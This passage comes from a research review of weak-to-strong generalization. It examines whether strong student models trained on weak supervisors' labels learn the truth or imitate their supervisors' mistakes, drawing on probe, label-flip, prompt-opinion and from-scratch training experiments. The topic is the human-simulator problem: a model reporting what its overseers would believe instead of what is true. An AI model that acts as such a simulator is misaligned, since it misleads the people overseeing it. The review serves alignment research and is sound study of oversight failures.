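Another possible explanation for the language-task results is that larger students copied fewer mistakes just because they knew more of the answers. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a mistaken supervisor must be right. Comparing the students with the ceiling model would help separate the two explanations. If the ceiling model also gets 15 of those 40 questions wrong, student B's 18 errors are only slight evidence of copying.

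In chess, a student can reject the supervisor's wrong move and choose another wrong move. Larger students agreed with the weakest supervisors less than smaller students did but solved about as many puzzles, and some did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. New mistakes may still be better than copied ones. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method of eliciting knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the people it assists, as long as its errors are not correlated with theirs.

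### A supervisor built from the student's own features

Burns and colleagues made imitation easy by using linear probes as both supervisors and student. The probes read activations from a medium-sized GPT-4-family model on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor could read only the first *k* activations and the student could read them all, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving zero weight to the activations that supervisor didn't read. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

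For comparison, the experimenters made two other kinds of weak labels:

| Source of the weak labels | Mistakes the student can predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on some of the student's activations | All | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| True labels with some flipped at random | None | Accuracy far above that of the labels |
| Probe on the first 300 activations, with some answers flipped at random | Only the probe's own | About the accuracy of the 300-activation probe |

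In the first setting, the student agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the limited data and a light penalty on the student's squared weights.

The student in this test was a linear probe, the tightest of the three restrictions, and it still learned to imitate its supervisor. Limiting the probe's size could not have prevented this, because a supervisor that reads 300 activations has only 301 parameters, while the most accurate probe may need a weight for every activation. A penalty on the number of activations used would favour the supervisor's rule, just as a simplicity penalty favours a human simulator when it has a shorter description than a direct translator. A heavier penalty on squared weights might have had a different effect, but the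 experimenters did not vary it.

The result also fits the misfit theorems, since a student that hardly disagrees with its teacher has almost no guaranteed gain. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of these theorems for a loss that compares probability distributions.

With random flips, nothing in the activations indicates which labels are wrong, so the student can't do better than to predict the truth. In the mixed setting, a student can surpass its labels while learning the supervisor's rule. Suppose the 300-activation probe is 80% accurate and the experimenters flip 20% of its answers. The labels are then 68% accurate, because a few flips turn a wrong answer into a right one. A student that recovers the probe's rule exactly is 80% accurate. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR is (80 − 68) / (90 −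 68), or 55%, even though it has learned all the probe's systematic mistakes.

The same could happen with human labels if people are careless as well as mistaken.

### Equally accurate labels with different mistakes

The SciQ experiment used frozen features and a single dataset. Burns and colleagues also created several sets of labels for each of a number of language datasets, all with the same accuracy as a real weak supervisor. They started with the true labels and flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's error rate, choosing one of these groups:

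- random examples
- the examples with the longest prompts, or those with the shortest
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the examples that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence

The PGR varied widely between these sets, so a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its student will do.

The errors on long prompts are especially easy to learn, because the student can fit them by giving the true answer to every short prompt and the opposite answer to every long one. A reporter like this, which tells the truth with one simple exception, might arise if people overlook a single trick. Students overfitted to these errors much faster than to those of a real weak model, which leaves less time for early stopping to work.

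A linear probe might resist this error. It can't reverse its answer for long prompts by adding one activation for truth and another for length, for the same reason that it can't test whether two variables are equal. It could reverse its answer only if the model already computed the combination of truth and length. Burns and colleagues did not compare probes with fine-tuned students on these labels.

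*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why equally accurate supervisors can have such different students. A student that projects its supervisor's answers onto a limited set of directions inherits only the errors in those directions. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, suppose the truth is (1, 0) and the student can use only the first feature. Supervisors with weights (0.8, 0) and (1, 2) both have an error of 0.04. The first supervisor's student inherits the whole error, while the second supervisor's student has none.

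*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* studies the same issue in language models. It tests whether the similarity between supervisor and student before weak-to-strong training predicts the gain, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites the study as evidence that gains depend on both the accuracy of the supervisor and student and how well they complement each other.

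A model's own mistakes should be among the easiest for it to learn. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained small models on arithmetic, partly on answers they had generated. The models performed well even when up to 80% of the training answers were random numbers, but their own errors did more harm than random errors when the training answers were about equally accurate.

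*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies labels affected by misleading cues that arise when some groups of examples are rare. Its remedy is to retrain the student, after ordinary weak-to-strong training, on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. Burns and colleagues had tried that loss without selecting examples and found no improvement. Selecting by confidence could also fail when the supervisor is easy to imitate, because the student may be most confident where it has learned to predict the supervisor's labels.

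### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

The most extreme test made imitation trivial. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt in which a speaker called the proposed answer correct or incorrect, always matching the weak label, and asked what the model thought. The student could now fit the labels by repeating the speaker's opinion. The average PGR across tasks fell to almost nothing:

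| Training | Original tasks | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

If the supervisor and ceiling are 20 percentage points apart, the gain from plain fine-tuning drops from about 4 points to 0.04. The confidence loss still produced a meaningful gain on several tasks but did little on most, probably because the student was already imitating the supervisor by the time the loss had much weight.

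Probably none of the three restrictions would help here. To copy the supervisor, the student only has to detect one word in the prompt, which a rank-1 adapter could surely do. A linear probe could do it if the final activations represent the speaker's opinion. The student would probably also learn to copy before it learned anything harder, so stopping early would leave it with the copying rule.

Imitation is easier in this test than in the SmartVault, where a human simulator has to predict an opinion that nobody has stated yet. But Burns and colleagues expect future models to predict such opinions very well.

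### Tests with people's opinions and mistakes

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also put an opinion in the prompt, but they did not train the model to repeat it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, along with a professor's answer that matched one of the two at random. They tried to identify the correct solution with several prompting methods and linear probes. Some probes used no labels, while others trained on correct labels for an easy task, comparing the size of two numbers.

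The professor's answer made every method less accurate, and most lost more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers instead changed the punctuation of a randomly chosen solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. Changing the tense of the verbs usually changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

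The professor is right half the time, so a method that always followed him would score 50%. A drop from 80% without his answer to 70% with it is what we'd expect if the method followed him on a third of the questions and otherwise performed as before. Accuracy fell even though the probes were no larger when the opinion was present, and those trained on the easy task had only correct labels.

Some of the loss may come from the model rather than the probes. A professor's answer is usually good evidence, so the model may represent the wrong solution as more likely to be right. A probe could then read the model's view accurately and still give the wrong answer. This explanation fits another of their tests less well. They asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, although the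 two were uncorrelated in the data. Only some combinations of many probes did better.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used real people's mistakes. Five annotators saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guessed which was the man's. They were right on 60% of the test questions but on only 53.8% of the 48 labelled examples that the researchers put in a prompt. The paper's own method uses no human labels and instead searches for a consistent set of answers that the model can predict from one another. This method and supervision with true labels both reached 80% accuracy, while prompting with the human labels did less well.

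This shows that a model can know more about a task than its human labellers do, but not that it imitated them. With about 26 correct labels and 22 wrong ones, the examples barely indicated what the task was. To detect imitation, researchers would need to know how often the model made the same mistakes as the labellers. The paper's method also depends on the concept being salient to the model. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

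*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using a model's ability to imitate its evaluators. During training, the model learns from oversight of varying quality and receives information about that quality. At deployment, developers ask for the judgment of an ideal evaluator, hoping the model will draw on knowledge that none of the real evaluators had. But a simulator of the best evaluator seen in training would also fit the training data, and it would miss whatever that evaluator missed.

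### Does ordinary training reject consistent falsehoods?

All these tests introduce the mistakes after pretraining. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, instead trained models from scratch on mathematical texts in which each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

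When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, though smaller models did not favor the correct solution. When the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, the share was 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which made them more probable, but the share was still only 49.3% among solutions of equal length. The model therefore did not favor correct solutions over consistently false ones that it had seen equally often.

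If training favours simple rules, it should reject a complicated false rule more strongly than a simple one. Krestnikov tested this with a rule that multiplies two numbers and then adds an offset from a table:

| Offsets in the table | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 51.9% |
| 16 | 52.6% |
| 64 | 51.3% |

The share did not rise with the size of the table, so Krestnikov no longer treats compression as an established explanation. The rule with one offset is also consistent, yet the model tended to report the truth instead of following that rule, and he cannot explain why.

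One researcher varied how he chose the wrong solutions in the training text for models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters. When the model could learn to predict which wrong solution would appear, the correct solution's share fell from 55% to 43%.

These models differ from students that draw on earlier knowledge, because they learned the truth and the mistakes together. They were also small and trained only briefly. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that ordinary training penalises a false rule in proportion to its description length.

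### What the experiments did not vary

The experiments vary the supervisor or the misleading opinion much more than they vary the restrictions on the student. Burns and colleagues used ordinary weak labels when they tried different LoRA ranks. Their SciQ students all had the same light penalty, and the test with the supervisor's answer in the prompt compared two losses. Canavan and colleagues tested probes and prompts but no fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. Theoretical work also tends to treat the restrictions separately, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists greater student capacity, heavier regularisation and early stopping as alternative explanations. None of these studies varies adapter rank, stopping time and probe size together for a supervisor that the student represents well.

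Such a comparison would be most informative where imitation is easy but not trivial. If the model can copy a word from the prompt, any restriction tight enough to stop the copying would probably also prevent the model from learning the task. If the model has to infer a person's opinion from what that person can see, the opinion and the truth may take similar amounts of information to report, so a tighter restriction could favour either.
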